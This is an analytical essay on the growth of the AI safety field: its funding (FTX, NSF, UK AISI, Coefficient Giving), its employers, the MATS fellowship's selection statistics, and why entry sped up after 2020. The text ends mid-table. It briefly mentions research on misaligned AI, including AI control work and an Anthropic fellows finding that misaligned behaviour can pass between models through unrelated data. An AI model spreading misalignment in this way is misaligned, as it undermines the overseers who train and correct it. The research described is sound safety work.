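Rose acknowledges that nearly all the data concern success stories. Someone who considered AI safety and chose ordinary ML instead was unlikely to be invited, so the survey has little data on what put people off. Most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, before the field's fastest growth. Open Philanthropy also mostly invited people its staff or advisers knew, who would naturally credit organisations in the same circle. An ML professor who took up safety after reading a conference paper probably wasn't on the list.

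Even people with accurate memories can't know what would have happened otherwise. Someone who recalls a decisive conversation with a careers adviser might have had a similar one with somebody else six months later. The survey helps show how people inside effective altruism came to work on AI safety, but by 2026 most authors of safety papers at the main ML conferences had no apparent connection to the field's organisations or funders.

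### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022 the field had a rich new donor, the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. It supported many organisations and individuals in AI safety and effective altruism until November, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund closed. If people stayed in AI safety because of donors' money, the sudden loss of this funding should have driven some of them out and discouraged others from joining.

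McAleese's estimate of technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, though a more thorough search explains part of the increase. Safety's share of papers at the main ML conferences rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Large amounts of replacement funding are unlikely to explain this growth, since Coefficient Giving, the largest remaining donor, made only $46 million in technical safety grants in 2024. Berger later called this a slow start.

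However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and the interest it created could have hidden considerable damage. Nobody counts the projects that never began, and estimates made three years apart may miss a researcher who spent 2023 looking for a new grant. Most conference authors had no link to a safety funder, so they had no FTX money to lose. Their growing numbers are evidence that ML researchers' interest didn't depend on this donor, but they are little help in judging what happened to the small organisations that did depend on it.

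The bankruptcy could support a better test. By November 2022, some people had received their whole grant, while others had been promised money that never arrived. Which group a person fell into depended partly on chance differences in timing. If the people who lost promised money left AI safety much more often than those who had been paid in full, that would be good evidence that grants had been keeping people in the field.

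### Public money

Government grants can help a career in ways a donor's money may not. Universities respect competitive awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, so an NSF grant for safety research could reduce the career penalty as well as pay for the work. The 2015 letter was part of the reason an NSF programme director contacted Russell, who then argued for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that professors like Russell had more influence over public funders than it had expected.

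The NSF did not launch a dedicated AI safety programme until February 2023, after a year of negotiation, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered American universities and nonprofits $20 million over two years, with up to $800,000 for a smaller project and $1.5 million for a larger one.

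NSF's rules made it harder to relabel other research as safety work. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and how they would test it. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. It also excluded research on securing systems against attackers, which ruled out some of the robustness work that had been popular at ML conferences.

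In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to eleven projects. About half concerned robots, vehicles, power networks or other autonomous machines. One looked for failures in self-driving software by testing it in rare but realistic situations. Only two were clearly about generative AI, including a Harvard project on its near-term and long-term safety. Engineers had worked on reliable control systems long before chatbots became a safety concern, so much of this money probably supported people already doing related research. NSF has since archived the call.

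The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tried harder to attract newcomers. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, was open to every discipline. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the institute hoped for experts from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI offered computing power and advice from its own alignment researchers. The fund began with over £15 million and grew to £27 million. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, arguing that no single organisation could make AGI safe.

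UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which were spread across eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists with named chairs who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received money to make AI training more predictable. Some winners already worked on AI safety, such as LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded.

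Of all these programmes, the Alignment Project seems the most likely to have changed what researchers work on, at least while the grants last. It is too early to know who will keep working on alignment afterwards. UK AISI could find out by comparing the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants who lost, for example by the share of their papers that deal with alignment five years from now. It may not be able to repeat the comparison with new applicants soon. When it announced the winners, it planned another round for the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

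### A billion dollars a year

Several people from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project have since helped to found Resolution, a research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the largest it has made for AI safety. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names the other founders, who all came from Irving's team or from Timaeus, an existing alignment group. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, had given up tenure to work on alignment. The grant therefore went to people already in the field, although *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites theorists and engineers to join them.

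The grant is part of a rapid expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Other donors are growing too. The figures below come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which covers slightly different work and relies heavily on estimates.

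| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |

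Much of the new money is expanding existing organisations. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a similar expansion at another nonprofit. Some of the people these organisations hire will be new to the subject, but the grants themselves went to researchers already committed to it.

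Some of the money is meant to bring in mathematicians. Twelve days after first talking with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) offers mathematicians open problems that need no experience in the field, much as *Concrete Problems* did for ML researchers a decade earlier. One problem is to determine how long a proof two programs need before each can verify that the other will cooperate.

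This expansion came too late to explain the growth in safety papers before 2025, and better AI systems seem to have been one of its causes. Berger writes that in the early years, a shortage of talented people and the lack of a clear strategy limited what his organisation could fund. In early 2025, its technical team saw that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier to do well. From then on, the main obstacles were money and people rather than a lack of useful research directions. The technical team's grants more than tripled that year, to $157 million.

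If Berger is right, then until about 2025 a lack of money wasn't the main constraint on technical safety research. A donor has some interest in believing this, because otherwise it should have given more, sooner. Researchers it turned down might remember those years differently. But safety's share of conference papers had already risen sharply by 2024, which supports Berger's view.

### One movement's money

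The people who fund a field may also influence what its members think. Ahmed and colleagues made a detailed version of this criticism in a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, which examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to Navaie's summary, they found that the community is close-knit, shares a jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has more influence on policy than its size would suggest.

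A newcomer might take career advice from one part of effective altruism, argue on a forum run by another part and then enter a competition judged by people from the same circle. People who aren't convinced by the arguments about existential risk will tend to leave, and those who remain then depend on colleagues and donors who agree with one another. Navaie calls the danger an epistemic monoculture, in which everyone shares the same assumptions and so nobody tests them.

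Open Philanthropy's own disclosures show how small this circle was in 2015. Five applicants to the Future of Life Institute's grant round had been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's contribution had worked. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. It would have been hard for a stranger with an unusual idea to compete on equal terms, though these ties aren't evidence of favouritism.

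Donors may also have affected which problems researchers chose. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and, according to Transformer, attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more lighthearted explanation, which was that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. Interpretability could still be a good idea even if both explanations are right.

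The association with effective altruism may have kept some researchers out of AI safety. Saphra compared academics' distrust of the community to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. In the entry model's terms, a grant from effective altruism could offer a researcher more money while also raising the stigma of accepting it. The number of recipients doesn't measure how many people this put off.

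An ethnography can describe how a community passes on its beliefs, but it can't show what its members would have believed had they not joined. Many may have joined because they already agreed. The criticism also applies much better to the dedicated organisations than to the ML researchers who now write most of the conference papers.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone else would pay for the work. Berger says very few philanthropists were taking the risks of rapid AI progress seriously when his organisation began funding it. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, and that effective altruism dominates the field partly because it arrived so early. The NSF programme supports this, since it started seven years after the Berkeley centre and was partly funded by a private donor.

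That explains well why one movement supplied so much of the money, but it doesn't answer the worry about shared assumptions, because even a sole donor can choose to fund people who disagree with it. Coefficient Giving's share of the listed funders' spending falls from about 70% in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, according to the *Bulletin*'s estimates. But more donors won't necessarily mean more independence, since Longview and Macroscopic have roots in effective altruism and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models safety researchers need to judge.

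## Who hired safety researchers, and who could not get in?

In the entry model, every researcher willing to work on AI safety finds a job. This was clearly false after 2022, when far more people applied than employers and training programmes could take. Since then, the size of the field has depended partly on how fast its organisations could hire, so head counts understate how many people wanted to join.

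### Four kinds of employer

Most posts are at universities, nonprofits, government institutes or AI companies.

| Employer | First safety posts | Pay | Job security | Models and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | A few at first, more after Berkeley's centre opened in 2016 | Low for students | Very high with tenure, low before it | Public models, small budgets |
| Nonprofits | 2000 | Usually below company pay | Depends on the next grant | More than universities, much less than companies |
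| Government institutes | 2023 | Usually below company pay | Depends on the government's priorities | Some test unreleased models by agreement with companies |
| AI companies | About 2015 | Highest | Teams come and go | The newest models, though not for every employee |

OpenAI opened in December 2015 and has employed AGI safety researchers since its founding, according to Fortune. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was leading its safety research by November 2017, when he appeared on TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). At DeepMind, three research scientists joined an AI safety group in 2016, though Business Insider couldn't establish when the group had formed. Two of the three already had ties to the early institutes. Viktoriya Krakovna, who had a Harvard doctorate in statistics, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Jan Leike was also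 a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The third, Pedro Ortega, had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning.

In 2017, Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues published a joint paper from the two companies on how a system could learn a goal from people's preferences between examples of its behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists it as further reading. The paper was recognisable ML research from two of the most admired employers in AI, so it probably did little harm to the researchers' careers.

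But there were few such jobs. McAleese estimated that each company had only about 10 technical safety staff in 2022. DeepMind's AGI safety teams nearly doubled in less than two years, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, to between 30 and 50 people. Those growth rates imply 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, so McAleese's estimate was probably low.

Companies can also reorganise their safety staff at short notice. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power then available. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received this and that OpenAI disbanded it within a year. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. Its seven members moved to other teams, according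 to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Companies offer two kinds of safety job. Researchers test new ideas, while engineers build the ones that work into products and have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research interviewed hiring managers and found that companies mostly fill the engineering posts from their existing staff, who already know the systems. People can't learn this work outside the companies, so outsiders compete mainly for the research posts.

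Universities give researchers more freedom to choose their questions, but the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Training one of the leading models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than any university department could afford. Krueger told the magazine that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the newest models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

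Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research offer something like a university's freedom at a faster pace. Their hiring priorities depend on their size. In 2024, MATS published 31 interviews about hiring as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Organisations with fewer than 10 full-time-equivalent staff wanted people with some experience who could run experiments quickly. Those with 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and good communicators. Large companies wanted experienced ML researchers to work through a backlog of experiments.

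Government institutes are the newest employers. The British institute, now UK AISI, opened in 2023 and employs technical researchers, some of whom came through fellowships. Direct experience of government matters more for policy jobs. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy.

### From application to job

A newcomer now usually gets into these jobs through a fellowship, and MATS runs one of the best known. Its summer 2026 round worked as follows, with the numbers coming from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

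1. **Application.** Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as experiments, theory or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed.
2. **Scoring.** A language model marked each remaining application against a set of criteria, and 804 people went through.
3. **Mentor.** Applicants chose the researchers they wanted to work with, who could set a task or hold an interview. Mentors ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.
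4. **Project.** Fellows did research under their mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing, meals and a research manager.
5. **Placement.** Fellows then looked for a job or for money to continue, with a project to show and a mentor who could recommend them.

In the experimental track, which attracted the most applicants, the score was

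0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS first multiplied the mark for research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the mentors' subjects, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants earn the same mark on all three parts but one has worked in a distant area, that person's total is 20% lower (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.80). The rule is reasonable for a programme of only 12 weeks, but it makes it harder for a good researcher from another subject to switch to AI safety.

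Anthropic runs its own fellowship. In one project, fellows used a model with a preference for owls to generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Anthropic explains that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, but only when both models started from the same base model.

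Applying can take a lot of time. MATS tells applicants that applying takes only one or two hours, but later stages take much longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on an earlier MATS round, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and not getting in. Applying to seven programmes took yeedrag about 60 hours and led to three offers. One was from SPAR, an unpaid online programme, which had first rejected yeedrag. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised by the rejection and got in touch, and yeedrag got a place after a conversation with the organisers.

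Even a long application predicts performance poorly. MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that scores on a coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This probably understates the test's value, since people admitted with low scores must have impressed somebody in another way. But all the information in the applications explained only 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. Many rejected applicants would presumably have done about as well as some of the fellows.

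### More applicants than places

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open competition. It accepted about 7% of completed applications in summer 2025 and 5.7% in summer 2026. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Most of that increase must have come before summer 2024, because MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the summer round in 2024, 1,454 in 2025 and 2,210 in 2026.

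The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, or about 360 of 1,296 people. MATS had around 100 places, so it must have turned away more than 250 of these applicants, even if every place went to one of them. The recorded share dropped to 8% in the following round, but the percentages for all education levels in that round add up to only 75%, so some of the data are probably missing.

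Acceptance rates at many other fellowships are below 3%. Yeedrag had heard that SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants and that ERA, a paid, in-person programme, accepted 1%. Such low rates somewhat overstate the competition, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 2,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 100 places, every programme accepts 5% of its applicants, but up to 500 people, or 25%, get a place somewhere. Programmes have also grown. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

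A rough estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Some of them will be counted more than once, since 21.5% of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had done at least two. Even so, existing organisations could not hire them all without growing extraordinarily fast.

### What the 80% figure leaves out

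MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Someone who independently checked over 600 alumni profiles from several fellowships also got roughly 80%, but had no formal definition of safety work and judged many cases by eye.

In an earlier survey of its first four programmes, MATS found that 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were doing alignment work, including 29% who were working independently. Some of the independent researchers were on short grants, an arrangement one former fellow found too stressful to continue. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others had stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them had.

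Even a perfect count wouldn't measure the fellowship's counterfactual effect. MATS selects people for their ability and interest in the subject, and many of them might have entered AI safety without it. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, so money was evidently not their reason for joining. As with grants, near misses offer a better test. MATS could compare the 63 people on its waiting list with the fellows whom mentors ranked only slightly higher.

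Such a comparison would also miss that when an organisation gives its only opening to a MATS graduate, another applicant doesn't get it. The fellowship may have led to a better appointment, but the field is no larger. Alumni responses to a 2025 MATS survey about what had helped them make this a real concern. Better research or technical skills came first, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. A CV or a reference can help one candidate beat another without making either a better researcher.

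A fellowship adds people to the field if it trains someone for a post that would otherwise stay empty, or if its alumni create new posts. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or companies. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The respondent from Timaeus thought a similar research programme would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

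### Too few people to learn from

Organisations with money to hire still turned away promising juniors. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 blamed a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with too few seniors looks for people who can choose a good question and pursue it without much help. Juniors usually learn to do this under supervision, which nobody has time to give them, so they don't become senior researchers and the shortage continues.

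The field's slow start worsened the shortage of experienced researchers. Someone with ten years' experience in 2025 must have started in 2015, when hardly anyone worked in the field. Whether stigma or lack of interest kept researchers out then, their absence still limited growth a decade later because they could not train others. Experienced ML researchers from other areas could fill some of the gap, particularly in safety work that resembles their own.

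Employers who can't risk a mistake also rely heavily on people they trust. The interviewees said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or hearing from a colleague who had. Ordinary academic references helped little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who worked well only under close supervision.

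These were impressions from 23 interviews, and MATS has an interest in concluding that the field needs more training. A shortage of supervisors also wasn't the only obstacle. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal limits on the number of posts prevented them from hiring.

*I got into AI at the worst time possible* describes the shortage of places first-hand. Its writer had planned since 2015 to work on AI, left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 and took a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later. Safety organisations that rejected the writer usually said they had received between 400 and 700 applications for the post. But the writer had also briefly run an AI start-up that drew more than 300 applicants for every role without advertising, so some of this competition was for AI jobs in general.

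One reader suggested going back to security work to protect AI models from theft. The advice was sensible, since a later analysis found that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills. Applicants were concentrating on alignment research, but employers also needed other skills.

### Managers, founders and operations staff

guneyulasturker wrote on the EA Forum that many people think AI safety training has concentrated too much on researchers, but gave no data. MATS's programme lends the claim some support. None of the five tracks in its summer 2026 round was for managers, founders or operations staff, the people who run an organisation's hiring, finances and events. The autumn round added a track for founders and people who want to build up the field.

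The shortage seems worst among senior operations staff. Organisations can hire an accountant from outside the field, but someone who runs a fellowship needs to know it. Generalist openings reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have both the experience and the background knowledge. MATS wants to double its team and fill more than 40 posts a year, according to its *Recruiting Lead*.

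Career incentives help explain the imbalance, since research usually brings more status in AI safety than management does, and technical posts often pay better. Students who organise university safety groups already have some of the skills a manager needs, but most study computer science or something similar and still want to become researchers. An organisation without a good manager can supervise fewer people, so this preference for research also makes it harder for junior people to find a place.

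There is much less evidence that the field lacks founders. Nobody publishes how many people try to start safety organisations, and MATS's 10% figure suggests that a fair number of its alumni try to.

### Have AI tools reduced demand for juniors?

Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that AI agents could now build whole features of a program. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted whatever the tools produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

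That was a forecast, and at the time of the interviews they still strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established line of research, the work they expected AI to take over. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 interviews had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

Training programmes have kept growing. MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026, and more than 40% of the first group of Anthropic's fellows joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. The sharp increase in applicants and the shortage of supervisors can explain why juniors struggled to find jobs, even if AI tools had no effect. But those tools have improved a good deal since the interviews, and a fall in hiring would take time to appear in placement figures. The number of junior posts advertised each year would be better evidence,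 if someone counted them separately from senior ones.

### Who gets left out

Many of the jobs and fellowships are in or near San Francisco and London. MATS prefers fellows to come in person and considers remote participation case by case. Policy jobs are often in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an analysis of rejection letters from more than 20 programmes, mentions people who can't get a visa, live in the wrong place or can't afford to attend. Nobody seems to have counted the people excluded for these reasons, which have nothing to do with ability.

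Money matters most in early and mid-career. Several of the programmes that are easier to enter, including SPAR, are unpaid, so they suit people with free time and another source of income. MATS's summer stipend was $1,250 a week plus housing and meals, while Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week. Either may be a good offer for a student, but an experienced engineer with a family would have to give up a permanent job for a few months' training, with no guarantee of work afterwards. These programmes are the main route into AI safety, and they are least convenient for experienced people, whom employers most want to hire.

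Contacts help at nearly every stage. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were a stronger signal for selection than any other references, which puts an ML researcher with no connection to the field at a disadvantage. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet a stranger first. Choosing acquaintances saves a small organisation time but makes it harder for the field to recruit outsiders.

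Nearly all the rejection letters included advice to apply again. About 26% of MATS's applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had probably improved, and those with little chance may not have reapplied. Reapplying also takes time and money that not every rejected applicant has.

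## Why did entry speed up in the 2020s?

In the field's early years, its largest donor struggled to find enough people to fund. By 2026, one fellowship was rejecting about 95% of applicants. Language models may have changed researchers' minds by making the danger believable and giving them something to experiment on. Respected scientists may have made it acceptable to worry. Or the field may simply have grown because more jobs and money became available.

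The number of technical safety researchers grew by roughly 20% a year until 2020, then at least doubled in two years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at the end of those two years, and the best-known warnings from senior scientists followed in spring 2023, so neither can have started the acceleration. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, is a better candidate because it came out in mid-2020.

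### Something to experiment on

Before large language models, a researcher could accept every argument about AI risk and still have a good reason not to work on it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio recalled that for years he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He also expected it to work quite differently from current systems, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and carried on with his own research.

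Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that AGI will resemble today's systems closely enough for today's safety experiments to apply. Those experiments are then worth a tenth of what they would be if the resemblance were certain. If a new AI system raises the chance to 60%, the experiments become six times as valuable, even though the researcher thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. In the entry model, this counts as a rise in concern.

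AI Impacts' surveys help test this because they ask separately whether alignment is important and whether it is worth working on now. Respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will do exactly what its designers asked for, which may not be what they wanted. In the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, two thirds of ML researchers called this at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the shares rose to 82% and 60%.

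Between the two surveys, the share of researchers who saw value in working on alignment right away rose by about 27 percentage points, and the share who thought it important rose by about 15. That is what one would expect if language models had made the problem easier to study. Researchers answered the 2022 survey between June and August, before ChatGPT's release. But the two surveys used different samples of researchers, and only 17% of those invited in 2022 replied.

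Until the models improved, even people who worked closely with them could find the worry silly. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, because it feared malicious use. It published the full model eight months later. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini describes going to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2 as Google's representative to argue that this caution was unreasonable. He was right that GPT-2 would do no harm, but he now thinks his reasons were wrong. GPT-2 was harmless because it wasn't very capable, and the people worried about later models had the better argument.

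If a lack of experiments held researchers back, people with access to the largest models should have entered first, followed by experimental ML researchers elsewhere as good models became public. Job security should have made little difference. Benaich and Hogarth estimate that safety staff at large AI labs grew quickly before ChatGPT's release, which fits this order.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems* proposed safety experiments that ML researchers could run without a language model, but the response was slow. That fits less well with the explanation that entry sped up because language models made experiments possible. Perhaps examples like a simulated robot knocking over a vase didn't persuade researchers that the danger was real.

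Some recent entrants also do work that doesn't require an AI model. Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician on OpenAI's safety team, won his 2026 Fields Medal for work that includes a proof of the André–Oort conjecture. According to the Alignment Journal, his recent research includes a taxonomy of AI catastrophes, written with Andrew Critch. Better AI may have made the risk more believable to theorists like him, but they didn't need models like GPT-3 to do this kind of work.

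### Hinton leaves Google and Bengio changes his mind

At the end of March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she laughed. Three weeks later, Krueger (2023) described the exchange in *Facing ai extinction* and asked why so few AI experts were speaking up. He wrote that many researchers still played down the danger.

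Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75 and had been at Google for a decade, spoke up less than two weeks after Krueger's article came out. Neuron Makers' *The Warning* recounts that he called Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in late April to resign so that he could speak freely. The New York Times published his warning on 1 May. Critics could not dismiss Hinton as a specialist in older methods, as they had been able to do with Stuart Russell. Hinton's course had introduced Krueger to deep learning.

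At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated it, and called 2023 a watershed. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported over 350 signatories, including executives and researchers. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out that Hinton and Bengio came first on the list, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading labs. An assistant professor who was nervous about working on AI risk could now cite two of the most famous people in the profession.

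A signature is weak evidence of belief, though. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement, then saw headlines about scientists warning of extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI among the risks worth taking seriously without panic. The statement's brevity helped it attract signatures, partly because people could interpret it in different ways.

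By Bengio's own account, his change of mind began with the technology, which gives little support to the idea that fear of colleagues had kept him quiet. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. Its successor, GPT-4, was visibly better at reasoning. He had spent over two years working on a way to give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he could imagine how the remaining gap might close. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

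Bengio read *Human Compatible*, by his respected colleague Russell, before its publication in 2019. He followed its argument about misaligned AI, but he says he hadn't absorbed what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He now thinks people find reassuring arguments because it hurts to believe that their life's work may do great harm. Avoiding that pain is a kind of career incentive, but a change in colleagues' opinions wouldn't remove it.

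He wrote this within months of changing his mind, so his memory was fresh, but people are poor judges of their own motives. He was also a senior professor with little to lose, so his case can't show what an untenured researcher felt. He thanked David Krueger, among others, for help with the essay. Krueger had argued with him on the laboratory's mailing list eight years earlier.

### Ten researchers waiting for each other

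Even if Bengio wasn't afraid of his colleagues, his and Hinton's statements may have freed other people to speak. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this could work, using riots as his main example. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten researchers all privately worry about AI, and each will say so publicly once enough of the others have.

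| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold if E is more cautious | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the thresholds in the upper row, A speaks without waiting for anyone, B speaks once A has, C speaks once A and B have, and so on until all ten have spoken. If E's threshold rises from 4 to 5, A, B, C and D still speak, but E and F each need five others to have spoken and only four have. Everyone from E to J stays silent, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

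An outsider can restart the cascade. If somebody like Hinton speaks, that makes five speakers, which is enough for E and F to speak too. Seven is enough for G and H, and nine is enough for I and J. The outsider has led six more people to speak, and none of them has changed their mind about AI.

A joint statement can do the same without Hinton. The six silent researchers can all sign on condition that the organiser publishes their names together, so none has to go first. This may be one reason the 2023 statement attracted so many names so quickly.

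The model explains how years of silence can end in a month, but it is easy to fit to any sudden change because nobody can observe the thresholds. A shock that reaches everybody at once would produce much the same burst. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were such shocks, and some people acted before Hinton did. Bengio signed a March 2023 open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. Guzey writes in *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024* that he fully committed to alignment in January 2023, when he decided he had to join OpenAI to work on it.

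Speaking out is also easier than changing jobs. A professor can sign a one-sentence statement in a minute and go back to computer vision research. The cascade could have increased entry only if students and junior researchers took those signatures as a sign that safety work would no longer hurt their careers.

### What researchers said anonymously

If stigma had been hiding widespread worry, anonymous surveys should have picked it up before 2023, and they did find a good deal of it. When the 2016 results came in, AI Impacts observed that public comments alone couldn't show whether worried researchers were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". Its survey suggested that the worry was widespread, since nearly half of respondents wanted more priority for safety research and only 11% thought it already had too much.

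Four surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences allow a rough comparison over time. AI Impacts ran the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A different team ran the 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

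| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
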